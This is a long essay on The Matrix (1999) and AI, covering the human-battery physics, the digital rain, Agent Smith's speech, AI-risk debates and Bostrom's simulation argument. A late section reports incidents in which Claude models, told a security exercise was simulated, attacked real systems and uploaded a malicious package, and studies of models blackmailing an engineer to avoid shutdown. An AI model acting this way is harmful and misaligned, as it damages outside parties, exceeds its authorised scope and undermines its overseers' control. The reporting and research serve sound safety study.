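# The Matrix (1999) as a picture of hostile AI

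## The story, the human power plant and the falling green code

Sisters Lana and Lilly Wachowski wrote and directed *The Matrix*, a science fiction action film that opened in the United States on March 31, 1999. In the film's future, intelligent machines have won a war against humanity and keep most of the survivors asleep in pods. The sleepers experience ordinary life in the Matrix, a simulation of a late-1990s city. People who talk about AI have borrowed from the film ever since, mostly its human batteries, green code, villain and false city.

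The film cost about $63 million and earned more than $460 million. It won four Academy Awards, for visual effects, film editing, sound and sound effects editing. In *The Matrix*, an *American Cinematographer* article, Probst (1999) quotes Lana Wachowski as saying the aim was "to make an intellectual action movie". Before opening the script, lead actors Keanu Reeves and Carrie-Anne Moss had to read the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation*, about images that have replaced reality, and Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, about machines and economies that organise themselves like living things. They also had to read Dylan Evans on evolutionary psychology.

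How much of this reached the screen is debatable. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Matrix, The* rates the film's grasp of Baudrillard as shallow. It also lists four films from 1998 and 1999 in which people wake from a constructed world (*The Truman Show*, *Dark City*, *eXistenZ* and *The Thirteenth Floor*), so the premise was hardly new. The Wachowskis added kung fu, a visual style from Japanese animation and a hero for younger audiences.

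### The story

Thomas Anderson (Reeves) writes software by day and breaks into computers by night under the name Neo. A hacker called Trinity (Moss) leads him to Morpheus (Laurence Fishburne), whom the authorities hunt as a terrorist. Agent Smith (Hugo Weaving) leads the hunt with other Agents in near-identical suits. Morpheus offers Neo a choice between a blue pill, which will let him wake in his own bed and believe what he likes, and a red pill, which will show him the truth. Neo takes the red pill and wakes in a pod of liquid, with cables plugged into his body and countless other pods around him.

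Morpheus's crew haul Neo aboard their hovercraft. The year is about 2199. Early in the twenty-first century people created an AI, which spawned a race of machines, and a war followed. Nobody on board knows who struck first, but they know that humans blackened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power, and that the machines turned to human bodies for energy instead. The last free city, Zion, lies deep underground, where the earth is still warm. From their ships the rebels hack into the Matrix to free others. Inside it they can bend the laws of physics, but anyone who dies there also dies in the real world. Agents are programs that can take over anybody who is still plugged in, and no one has ever fought one and lived.

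Morpheus thinks Neo is "the One", the man prophesied to end the war. Cypher (Joe Pantoliano), a crewman sick of the cold and the gruel, betrays Morpheus to Smith in return for a rich new life in the Matrix and no memory of the old one. Smith interrogates Morpheus, likens humanity to a virus, and tells him that the machines designed the first Matrix as a perfect world where nobody suffered. People's minds rejected it, and in Smith's words "entire crops were lost". Smith thinks this happened because human beings define reality through misery. The machines then rebuilt the Matrix to simulate the end of the twentieth century.

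Neo and Trinity rescue Morpheus. Smith then shoots Neo dead in a hotel corridor. On the ship, Trinity tells Neo's body that she loves him, and he gets up inside the Matrix, now able to see it as code. He destroys Smith. In the last scene he telephones the machines, promises to show people "a world without you", and flies away.

### The sum behind the human battery

In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus tells Neo that each human body produces more bioelectricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTUs of heat. He says that this, "combined with a form of fusion", gives the machines all the energy they need.

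Neither of Morpheus's figures is enough to work out how much power a human body produces. Voltage is electrical pressure, and the power a battery delivers also depends on its current. A BTU, or British thermal unit, is a quantity of energy, about 1,055 joules, and Morpheus never says how long a body takes to produce his 25,000. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, sets aside the difference between energy and power as a technicality, but the whole calculation depends on it.

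If Morpheus means 25,000 BTU of body heat a day, each person gives off about 26 million joules, an average of 305 watts. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules and, lying still in a pod, gives off nearly all of it as heat, at a rate of 97 watts. Morpheus's figure is about three times too high. The real figure is about 7,900 BTU a day, within the range of 6,000 to 10,000 that Wheeler quotes from the writer Kevin Carr. If Morpheus means 25,000 BTU an hour, each sleeper would have to give off more than seven kilowatts, as much as several electric heaters.

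Heat is also a poor thing to harvest. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 that an engine running on heat can turn only part of it into work, and that the ceiling depends on the two temperatures between which the heat flows. For a body at 310 kelvin (37 °C) and surroundings at 290 kelvin (17 °C), the ceiling is

1 − 290/310 ≈ 0.065

or a little over 6%. Six percent of 97 watts is about 6 watts, enough for one LED bulb. A planet without sunlight would be colder, which helps: at 250 kelvin the ceiling rises to 19% and the yield to about 19 watts, provided the pod keeps the sleeper from freezing. No real engine reaches the ceiling.

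Even the combined body heat of all humanity would be a poor source of power. The Physics Forums thread *Why the 'Matrix Movie' is unrealistic*, started by the user Chaos' lil bro Order, put the total at about 600 gigawatts, well below the world's electricity production. That figure assumes all the heat is usable. Applying Carnot's limit at room temperature reduces it to just under 40 gigawatts, roughly the output of forty large reactors.

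The biggest problem is that the body creates no energy. Its heat and bioelectricity both come from food. The machines would therefore have to supply 97 watts' worth of nutrients to get 6 watts back, not counting the power needed for the pumps, the pods and the computers that run the Matrix. Burning the food in an ordinary power station at 40% efficiency would yield 39 watts. Wheeler assumes a more generous 25% efficiency for the body, but that is roughly the efficiency of working muscles, and people in pods do no work. He adds that cows would be a better choice because they eat only plants and wouldn't rebel.

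Morpheus has seen machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living, but the dead would not supply enough food. The astronomer Mike Brotherton pointed out on his blog (2009) that to keep the population level, each person could eat only one other person in a lifetime, which he reckoned at 100 pounds of meat. At a generous 2,000 kilocalories per kilogram, that lasts about 45 days. Crops could not make up the difference because nothing grows under the black sky, and if anything did, the machines would get more energy from burning it than from feeding it to people.

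Brotherton suspects that the line about fusion is a "science patch", added after somebody raised these same objections to the script. If so, it doesn't fix the problem, because machines with fusion would not need people for power. Screenwriter John August's blog quotes the same complaint, that compared with a fusion reactor, a human with all the upkeep a human needs is a ridiculous way to make power.

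Wheeler offers the cleverest explanation for the human power plant. In the third film, *The Matrix Revolutions*, a program says that every program must have a purpose or be deleted. Wheeler supposes that the machines applied this law to their prisoners after the war, and that "battery" was a legal fiction that gave each human a purpose, so the machines did not have to kill them all and risk a civil war among themselves. He counts the painless first Matrix as evidence that the machines meant to be kind, although Smith calls the people who died in it "crops". The explanation is consistent, but Wheeler grants that the Wachowskis may not have intended it.

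Other characters support Morpheus's account of the power plant, although he admits to having only "bits and pieces of information" and could be mistaken. Cypher, bargaining with Smith, asks for his body to be put back into a power plant, and one of the crew calls Neo "coppertop", after a brand of battery. In Probst's article, the cinematographer, Bill Pope, also describes the machines as using people as batteries and "drawing off the BTUs we produce".

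The plot of *The Matrix* requires living captives, because without them there would be no simulated city and nobody to free. The film explains that the machines use people as batteries, but the energy figures don't add up. A machine that cared only about energy would have no use for human bodies. The blog essay *Matrix entropy* is more favorable to the power plant as a metaphor for slavery and exploitation, which is probably the best way to read it.

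### Did an earlier script use brains as processors?

There is a popular excuse for all this. In the original script, the story goes, the machines used human brains as computer processors, and the studio swapped in batteries because it feared that audiences of 1999 would not follow. August proposed much the same thing as a fix, with people as "organic CPUs". It would indeed be a better plot. The machines would spend food energy to get computation, which breaks no law of physics, and a brain runs on only about 20 watts. (It has its own hole: if the brain is busy all day living in 1999, how much of it is left over for the machines?)

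No draft, interview or studio memo has turned up to support the story. Wheeler calls it a persistent rumour, and *Matrix entropy* calls it "Internet lore". Part of it is plausible, because Lana Wachowski told Probst that the script sat around for years because "hardly anybody in town even understood it". But the density of the whole script baffled Hollywood, and she mentions no change to the power plant.

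The processor idea does appear in official material from the time, which may be how the rumour started. Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath" was commissioned for the film's online publicity campaign, according to The Independent's *Fragile Things, by Neil Gaiman*. *Matrix Comics*, on the fan site Matrix Resolutions, says that in the comic version the people in the pods serve as the machines' processor and memory as well as their power supply. Gaiman wrote the story after reading the script, as the blog Dynamic Subspace notes from his introduction, so he might have found the idea there, but he might as easily have made it up or picked it up elsewhere. *Re: Matrix Shmatrix*, an April 1999 message to a mailing list of futurists called the Extropians, already described earlier novels (recognisably Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* series) in which AIs secretly borrow processing time from human brains.

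The rumoured processor draft remains unconfirmed, and the Wachowskis' later work counts against it. Fresh Catch's *Q&A RELOADED* (2003) reproduces part of a 1999 online session in which they told fans that they had written out the history of the war in some detail and hoped to tell it as anime. They did so in *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of animated shorts. By then the first film was a huge hit, and if a studio had forced the batteries on them, this was their chance to restore the processors. Yet Wheeler reports that the short about the war, "The Second Renaissance", keeps people as the power source and calls the arrangement the "very essence" of the machines' new age.

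### The digital rain

The film opens with columns of green characters running down a black screen, which fans call the digital rain. The characters represent the code of the Matrix. The rebels watch it on their ship's monitors because, Cypher explains, there is too much information to turn into pictures. He has learned to read the code and says, "All I see is blonde, brunette, red-head." At the end, Neo sees it without a monitor, in the walls of a corridor and in the bodies of the three Agents.

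Simon Whiteley designed the characters at Animal Logic, an Australian effects studio. His first version was three-dimensional type that clicked over as it tumbled. The Wachowskis liked it but wanted something closer to Japanese comics and animation, as Whiteley recalls in befores & afters' *Secrets of ‘The Matrix’ code* (2019). He tried the three Japanese scripts, found two too fiddly, and settled on katakana, the angular script used mainly for foreign words. He drew the characters by hand, using his wife's cookbooks and his children's alphabet books as models, and mixed in Arabic numerals. Other descriptions of the typeface also list Latin letters. He then mirrored the characters so that viewers would seem to be inside the code looking out. The green came from old computer monitors.

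At first the code ran across the screen and looked unremarkable. Whiteley went back to the cookbooks, noticed that the text ran down the page, and asked his colleague Justen Marshall to make the code do the same, which created the rain effect. Whiteley thinks it works because it looks like water on a window, with a bleak world outside. Lilly Wachowski told Motherboard she thought Lana came up with the idea of rain on a window pane. Both accounts may be right, since the designs went back and forth many times and Whiteley never met the sisters while he was drawing.

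*An analysis of the behaviour of the digital rain in The Matrix*, a study of the opening sequence, isolates single columns and finds that light travels down the screen while each character stays in place. A character may also change into another one.

The story that the code came from cookbooks has been exaggerated. Loveridge (2017), in *The Matrix's Green Scrawling Code was Scanned from Cookbooks*, reported that the code is a series of Japanese recipes, and Whiteley has encouraged the joke by talking of sushi. But in his own statement for the industry body Ausfilm (2019), he said that he drew some of the characters and that a computer script made them fall at random. The code therefore contains no recipe to read. His wife, Miki, also objects to the sushi claim because cooks normally write the word in the other two Japanese writing systems. She thinks teriyaki and ramen are more likely.

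The design drew on earlier uses of green text. Many computer terminals displayed green text on black into the 1980s, and the opening credits of *Ghost in the Shell*, a 1995 Japanese animated film that strongly influenced the Wachowskis, used streams of green characters. In *Digital Rain*, the artist Pattinson acknowledges both sources but still ranks the Matrix version as the most influential picture of raw code in popular culture. Green also appears throughout the rest of the film. Pope told Probst that he and the directors wanted the simulated world to look unappealing and agreed that green was the most unappealing colour.

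### From film effect to stock picture of AI

The falling green code appeared first in screensavers, then became a standard illustration for anything to do with computers, and later for AI. A typical example is Adobe Stock's *A Matrix-Like Code Stream*, a picture of green columns sold with a caption about the "computational power" of AI systems. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher explains that journalists mostly depend on stock libraries, which offer little besides blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching a screen of code (now blue instead of green).

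The fullest criticism comes from Better Images of AI, a project that collects and commissions alternative pictures of the technology. In *Better Images of AI*, Dihal and Duarte (2023) include "descending code" in a list of eight things to avoid that also includes white robots, glowing brains and white men in suits. They argue that the code reminds viewers who recognise the film of a future in which AI has enslaved humanity, while other viewers see symbols they can't read and may conclude that AI is not for them to understand. Wageningen University & Research's *How to depict artificial intelligence?* passes the advice on to the university's scientists.

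Dihal and Duarte drew on four roundtables and four workshops, part of a year of conversations with more than a hundred people from technology, the media, research and the arts. These discussions are decent evidence of what professionals dislike, but they can't show how common falling code is among pictures of AI or how the pictures affect viewers, because nobody counted the pictures or tested their effects.

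The falling green code is also a problem as a borrowed image of AI because, for most of the film, it depicts the simulated city. It shows what an artificial mind is made of only in the last corridor scene, and even there it is misleading. A present-day language model gets its behaviour from billions of numbers set during training, and its own developers cannot read those numbers off a screen the way Cypher reads the code.

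AI-generated pictures may be making the habit worse. The green columns at Adobe Stock, for example, are labelled "Generated with AI". The design group AIxDESIGN worked with the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision on the *Archival Images of AI Playbook* (2024), a 38-page guide to illustrating AI with old archive pictures (AIhub, *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI*, 2025). In it, the group complains that "walls of code" make the technology seem almost god-like, and that image generators repeat and intensify such clichés when asked for a picture of AI.

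## Agent Smith's speech and the film's place in talk of AI risk

Agent Smith is the machines' one real spokesman in *The Matrix*. After the Agents capture Morpheus, they chain him to a chair in an office tower and inject him with a drug to make him give up the access codes to Zion's computers. While they wait, Smith shares a revelation he had when he tried to classify the human species.

Agent Smith says that every mammal instinctively reaches a balance with its surroundings, but humans do not. They move into an area, multiply until they have used up every natural resource, and can survive only by spreading to another area. He says the virus is the only other organism that behaves this way, and concludes that human beings are "a disease, a cancer of this planet" and the machines are the cure. Almost every step of this argument is wrong, though Hugo Weaving's slow, precise delivery makes it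 sound like biology.

### Smith's biology and the reindeer of St Matthew Island

Reindeer refute Smith's claim about mammals. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 24 female and five male reindeer on St Matthew Island, 128 square miles of wolf-free tundra in the Bering Sea. By the summer of 1963 there were about 6,000. The biologist David Klein, who counted them that year, returned in 1966 and found 42 reindeer and many skeletons. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, the one surviving male had abnormal antlers and probably could not breed. Within about a decade, the island had no reindeer.

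Klein argued in 1968 that the herd had eaten nearly all the lichen it relied on in winter and then starved in a season of extreme snow. *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), by Miller, Barry and Calvert, attributes the crash to the weather. By their reckoning, the herd had grown by an average of 32% a year for 19 years, doubling every two and a half years, and the cows had as many surviving calves in 1963 as in 1957. They doubt that a shortage of food alone could have killed 99% of the animals in a single winter. If they are right, the story works less well as a parable of overconsumption, but it still doesn't support Smith's claim that mammals reach a balance with their environment, because the herd's growth had not slowed when the snow came.

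People put the reindeer on the island, as Smith could point out, but the animals multiplied on their own. When a wild mammal's numbers stay level, predators, hunger and disease are usually the reason, and Klein thought the island had too few of these checks.

Smith's claim about humans has more truth in it. People have stripped forests, emptied fisheries and moved on. But world population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, largely because couples chose to have fewer children. The people Smith sees every day are also unrepresentative, since the machines grow them.

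Smith's comparison of humans with viruses adds very little. Bacteria, algae and reindeer also multiply until something stops them, and plenty of viruses don't destroy their hosts (most adults carry some herpes virus for life, usually with little harm). Humans are still mammals, however their population grows, because they have hair and feed their young on milk.

Even if Smith were right about all of this, a description of how humans behave wouldn't establish a right to destroy them. Nobody thinks the reindeer deserved extermination for eating the lichen. Some critics hear racial rhetoric in the passage where Smith calls humans a "disease", and the word hides the gap in his argument because everyone agrees that diseases should be eliminated. He treats the planet as the patient, but the machines make no attempt to restore its dark, ruined surface, and they keep the humans he calls a disease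 alive in endless fields of pods.

Smith doesn't seem to care much about the planet. He sends the other Agents out, removes the earpiece that links him to them, and tells Morpheus that he hates the Matrix, above all its smell. He still does his job, but only because he can leave the Matrix once he gets the codes and Zion falls. This confession is closer to what AI researchers worry about than the virus speech is. The machines built Smith to police the Matrix, and he has acquired an aim they did not intend, which is misalignment.

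In the sequels, Smith comes to fit his own definition of a virus. He survives his destruction, no longer answers to the machines, and copies himself over people and programs until he fills nearly the whole Matrix. The machines can't stop him and have to make a deal with Neo.

Smith's name and argument have also appeared outside the films. In a 2013 advertisement for General Electric, Weaving played many copies of Smith in a hospital, one of whom offers a boy a red or a blue lollipop. During the first lockdowns of 2020, people posted pictures of clear skies and returning wildlife with the caption "we are the virus", which others soon turned into a joke. Smith reaches the same conclusion in his speech, though it is hard to know how many people had the film in mind. AI researchers have borrowed his name too, including for a 2024 paper on how harmful behaviour can spread from one AI agent to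 another.

### The film as a picture of deepfakes and persuasion

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival and listed several ways this could happen. BBC News' *AI threats* (2023) matched films to items on the list: *The Terminator* to weapons, *2001: A Space Odyssey* to systems that deceive people or develop their own goals, and *The Matrix*, in which machines have conquered the world, to misinformation.

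The article's main source for this was Stephanie Hare, a researcher in AI ethics, who uses the film to start conversations with clients about misinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or sound). She then moves on to elections, stock market manipulation and civil rights. This is a sensible way to begin because the film makes it easy to grasp the fear of not being able to tell real from fake. The comparison is less useful for deciding what to do. A deepfake is one false item in a real world, so a viewer can check it against other recordings or ask the person it shows, while someone asleep in the Matrix has nothing outside it to check against. A client who took the comparison literally might decide to trust nothing, which would benefit the people who make deepfakes.

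In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a *New York Times* essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) argue that *The Matrix* assumed AI would have to take physical control of human brains before it could control society, when language would be enough. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harms of social media. They argue that people already see the world through stories, laws, news reports and religions, so an AI that can produce all of these better than humans could trap people in illusions "without shooting anyone or implanting any chips in our brains". They add that if an AI did need someone shot, it could persuade humans to do it.

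This improves on the film's plan and doesn't require using people as a power source. But the essay offers little evidence for it. Harari and colleagues assert in one sentence, without demonstrating it, that the simple AI behind social media feeds has already "unraveled democracy". Their best example, that Americans can no longer agree on who won elections, also differs from the film, where everybody shares the same illusion and has very little to disagree about. If AI persuasion works the way they describe, it might divide people into many small groups, each with its own illusion, that argue with one another.

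### The complaints that it misleads

Many people who work on AI dislike the film. In the late 2010s, the technology site CNET asked some of them to name the best and worst films about AI. CBS News' *When Hollywood does AI, it's fun but farfetched* lists *The Terminator* as the least realistic and *The Matrix* as the "least favorite".

One complaint was that Hollywood gives machines human characteristics. This applies to Smith, who is disgusted, bored and vain, but less to the machines as a whole, which farm people for energy rather than out of spite.

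The experts also objected that machines will not spontaneously become conscious or turn evil. Morpheus describes the first AI as "a singular consciousness" and never explains how it came about. But software can do damage without being conscious, so this objection is a stronger criticism of the film's science than of the idea that AI could be dangerous.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, complained that the film has "a silly premise (humans make terrible batteries!)" and poor storytelling. The arithmetic supports his point about batteries.

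The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had made a more general case in 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the site Read the Sequences. A storyteller has to pick one future and fill it with detail, and can never write "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodies the alternative with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. The audience remembers the storyteller's future as though it had happened somewhere, and treats it as a precedent.

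He measures the evidence needed in bits. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. If a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* takes 100 bits to describe, it is one of 2<sup>100</sup> possible futures, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. The first 98 bits would narrow these down to four, and two more would identify the right one. Anyone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has therefore skipped nearly all the work of narrowing down the possibilities. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but the reasoning applies to any detailed story.

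Yudkowsky also objects that the film makes people think of robot armies and of who will win, when a much more intelligent AI might leave nothing to fight about. That is probably his strongest point. His argument works against people who use *The Matrix* as evidence, but it has less force against Hare, who uses the film to explain something that already exists.

Other researchers went further and said there was little to fear. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, Edward Grefenstette of Facebook's AI laboratory told BBC News' *Why Terminator* that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen", because progress still came in narrow skills within controlled settings. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in the same article that the best systems could not even control the body of a mouse. By 2023 Bengio had signed an open letter warning of AI's dangers, as Baker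 (2024) notes in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*.

### Replies from defenders of science fiction

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum from the early 2020s, the user skluug argues that films about rogue AI are much closer to the real worry than experts like to admit. The worry is that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. *The Terminator* has the same premise. Its AI, Skynet, attacks because humans try to switch it off, not because it hates them. Denying the resemblance, skluug argues, is dishonest and confuses listeners when the expert then describes something that sounds just like the film. Fiction can also help a cause. The philosopher Toby Ord credits two asteroid films of the 1990s with helping to win support for asteroid tracking.

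In *Followup on Terminator*, the same writer admits to not being very confident in this thesis and says that commenters raised some valid objections. The original essay also concedes rather easily that *The Matrix* is about machines hating humanity, suggesting that critics who complain of this have confused Skynet with Smith. Smith does hate humanity, but the other machines run the power plant for a practical reason, much like the one skluug defends in Skynet's case.

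Another reply is that AI in fiction was never meant as a forecast. Isabella Hermann, who studies science fiction and politics, argued in 2021 that it works better as a metaphor for human and social problems. The investor Nathan Benaich similarly told BBC News in 2023 that science fiction reveals more about its makers and their culture than about technology. Baker, by contrast, lists *The Matrix* among films that can act as cautionary tales about AI. Hermann's view answers the objection about batteries, because a metaphor doesn't have to be technically plausible. But if she is right, people who fear AI can't cite the film in support.

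### Claude and the simulation that was real

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents that bear on both the complaints and the replies. In each one, a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a security exercise in which it had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. Its instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet open. This reversed the situation in *The Matrix*, because the model had been told that the real world was a simulation.

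Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service and registered with PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It then uploaded a malicious package, which fifteen systems installed, and used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

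In July Anthropic explained that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise, but its September assessment was more critical. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, but other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with clearer hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it and attacked.

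Anthropic diagnosed biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. These findings support the complaint about human motives, because nothing in the incidents resembles Smith's disgust or his wish to escape. They also undermine Grefenstette's reassurance, since the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and the models did harm simply by pursuing a task too hard. Looking for money to get a phone number to get an email account is closer to the practical motive behind the power plant than to anything in the virus speech. The rebels are arguably the film's closest match to Opus 4.7, because they shoot their way through a lobby full of guards although they know that people who die in the Matrix really die.

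### Effects on audiences and on models

*How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the researcher Timnit Gebru as saying that popular culture has a "huge power to shape peoples' thinking". It also describes American defence officials who use references to popular culture to explain military AI. Yudkowsky reports that when he brought up advanced AI, the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time.

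These accounts show that the films come to mind quickly, but they are weak evidence that the films changed anyone's beliefs. People who already distrust machines may enjoy such films more. To test whether the film changes beliefs, researchers would have to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's views with those of people who had not seen it.

This kind of experiment is easier with language models, because researchers can choose the text the models are trained on. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Some researchers worry that a model trained on a lot of text about treacherous AIs will act treacherously when told that it is an AI.

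Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this on small models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained four versions on data that differed in its text about AI. Two versions received extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a difficult choice and behave either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the new system loyal to the old one's values. Some scenarios matched the extra documents, and others came from a textbook that the researchers had not used for those documents.

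| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing between two options gives 50%, so the third model did no worse than chance. The effect was clearer when the bad documents came only in the last 1% of training, which raised the rate on matched questions to 74%. But after standard safety training, the model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout did better than the ordinary one (27% misaligned against 35%, with only basic instructions).

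None of this isolates the effect of films. The filter looked for fictional villains, and the published examples are HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS and *The Terminator*. *The Matrix* is not among them, but the filter also dropped any page that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills", so it probably removed much of the writing about the film too. It also removed research papers and news about AI companies. In all, it removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, and any of that could account for the fall from 45% to 31%. Tice and colleagues also tried adding stories about kind AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than documents that dealt directly with the dangerous choices.

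In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success with stories. They investigated why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They suggest that Claude mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs that it "most likely" learned from science fiction. Anthropic's public explanation, quoted in the Ars Technica article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, blamed internet text that shows AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

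Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with newly generated stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, but this doesn't show that hostile stories caused the blackmail, because the training could have reduced it whatever the cause. A more direct clue is that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a different name, as if it were playing a character. But the team's most efficient training used no stories about AI. It used conversations in which Claude advised people with ethical dilemmas, and it cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%.

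## The simulated world and the simulation argument

*The Matrix* interested philosophers mainly because of its simulated city. A computer supplies the sleepers' sensory input and reads the signals from their nerves, so when Neo decides to lift an arm, his simulated arm moves while his real one stays still in the pod.

Neo's situation closely resembles the brain in a vat, a stock case in philosophy. A scientist removes a brain, keeps it alive in a tank and wires it to a computer, which sends it the signals a body would have sent. The computer also receives the brain's own signals, so when the brain tries to walk, it sees the scenery move past and nothing seems wrong. René Descartes used an evil demon for the same purpose in 1641. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2003) finds only small differences between Neo's case and the brain in a vat. Neo's brain is still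 in a body, and machines have taken the scientist's place.

A sceptic uses the brain-in-a-vat case to argue that I do not know I have hands, because I cannot rule out that I am a brain in a vat, and if I am one, I have no hands. The same goes for almost everything else I believe about the outside world. The sceptic doesn't need any evidence that such vats exist, because the argument requires only that they are possible and that nobody inside one could tell.

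The brain-in-a-vat argument is weak because it gives no positive reason to think that we are in a vat, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005). Someone who accepts every step can still put the chance at one in a trillion and ignore it.

### Bostrom's three options

Bostrom's own argument does offer a reason. He begins by trusting science, including what it suggests about the computers of the far future. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), he argues that at least one of three claims is true:

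1. Almost all civilisations at our level die out or stall before they become "posthuman", meaning that they have most of the technology physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument assumes that minds can run on computers, a view philosophers call substrate-independence. On this view, silicon chips could support consciousness as well as neurons do, provided they did the right processing. Bostrom needs only the fairly modest claim that a program would have experiences if it copied a brain's workings in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. He takes this as given and admits that not everyone accepts it.

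The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that a simulated being could be conscious. He suspects that experience depends on biological processes, such as electrical oscillations in neurons, which a computer could represent without having. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), Chalmers replies that the parts of a computer act on one another, so the computer has the pattern and doesn't just describe it. He doesn't claim to have settled the matter, but he adds that a doubter who gives a 10% chance that conscious simulations are possible, and another 10% that somebody builds them in large numbers, has conceded a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

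Bostrom also has to show that there could be enough computing power for the simulations. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers have already sketched, might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. It could simulate that history in about a millionth of a second.

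The formula that connects the three claims is short:

f<sub>sim</sub> = (f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub> × N) / (f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub> × N + 1)

Here f<sub>sim</sub> is the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations. The fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman is f<sub>P</sub>, and f<sub>I</sub> is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations and have the means. N is the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The 1 stands for the original, unsimulated history. Each simulation holds about as many people as that history did, so the number of people cancels out. (This takes for granted that the civilisations that run simulations had early populations of roughly the usual size.)

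If 1% of civilisations mature, 1% of those run simulations, and each of these runs a million, then f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub> × N is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and the simulated fraction is 100/101, or about 99%. With only a thousand simulations each, the product is 0.1 and the fraction falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The argument therefore depends on N being enormous, which is why Bostrom spends so long on the planet-sized computer. If N is large enough, the simulated fraction can be low only if f<sub>P</sub> or f<sub>I</sub> is almost zero, and those two possibilities are his first two claims.

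### From a fraction to a belief

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to how confident any one person should be that they are simulated. If a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and you have no information about which group you belong to, your confidence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If 60% of the population carry it and you have never been tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it too.

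Some philosophers think we have evidence that we are not simulated. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that most programs that produced experiences would produce poor, fragmented and chaotic ones, so a rich and coherent life is evidence against being simulated. This is a good objection to the idea that we are in some simulation or other, but a weaker one to Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom counts only simulated people whose experiences are like ours and so already excludes the chaotic programs.

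Another reply is that a person's evidence includes the actual wooden desk in front of her, which no simulated person has. Chalmers responds in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024) that if nine in ten zoo zebras were perfect holograms, a visitor looking at a real one should still be 90% confident that it was a hologram. That seems right, and it suggests that the indifference step is one of the stronger parts of the argument.

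None of this shows that we live in a simulation. Bostrom claims only that one of the three options is true, though people often say he claims that we live in a simulation. In a 2003 newspaper article, he thought it might be reasonable to divide one's confidence about evenly among the three. In the 2005 essay, he suggested "something like 20%" for the simulation hypothesis. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he preferred to give no number, partly because one might convey false precision, and wrote only of a "substantial probability". He was right to drop the 20%, which never came from the formula, since nobody knows the values of f<sub>P</sub>, f<sub>I</sub> or N.

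### What the argument owes to the film

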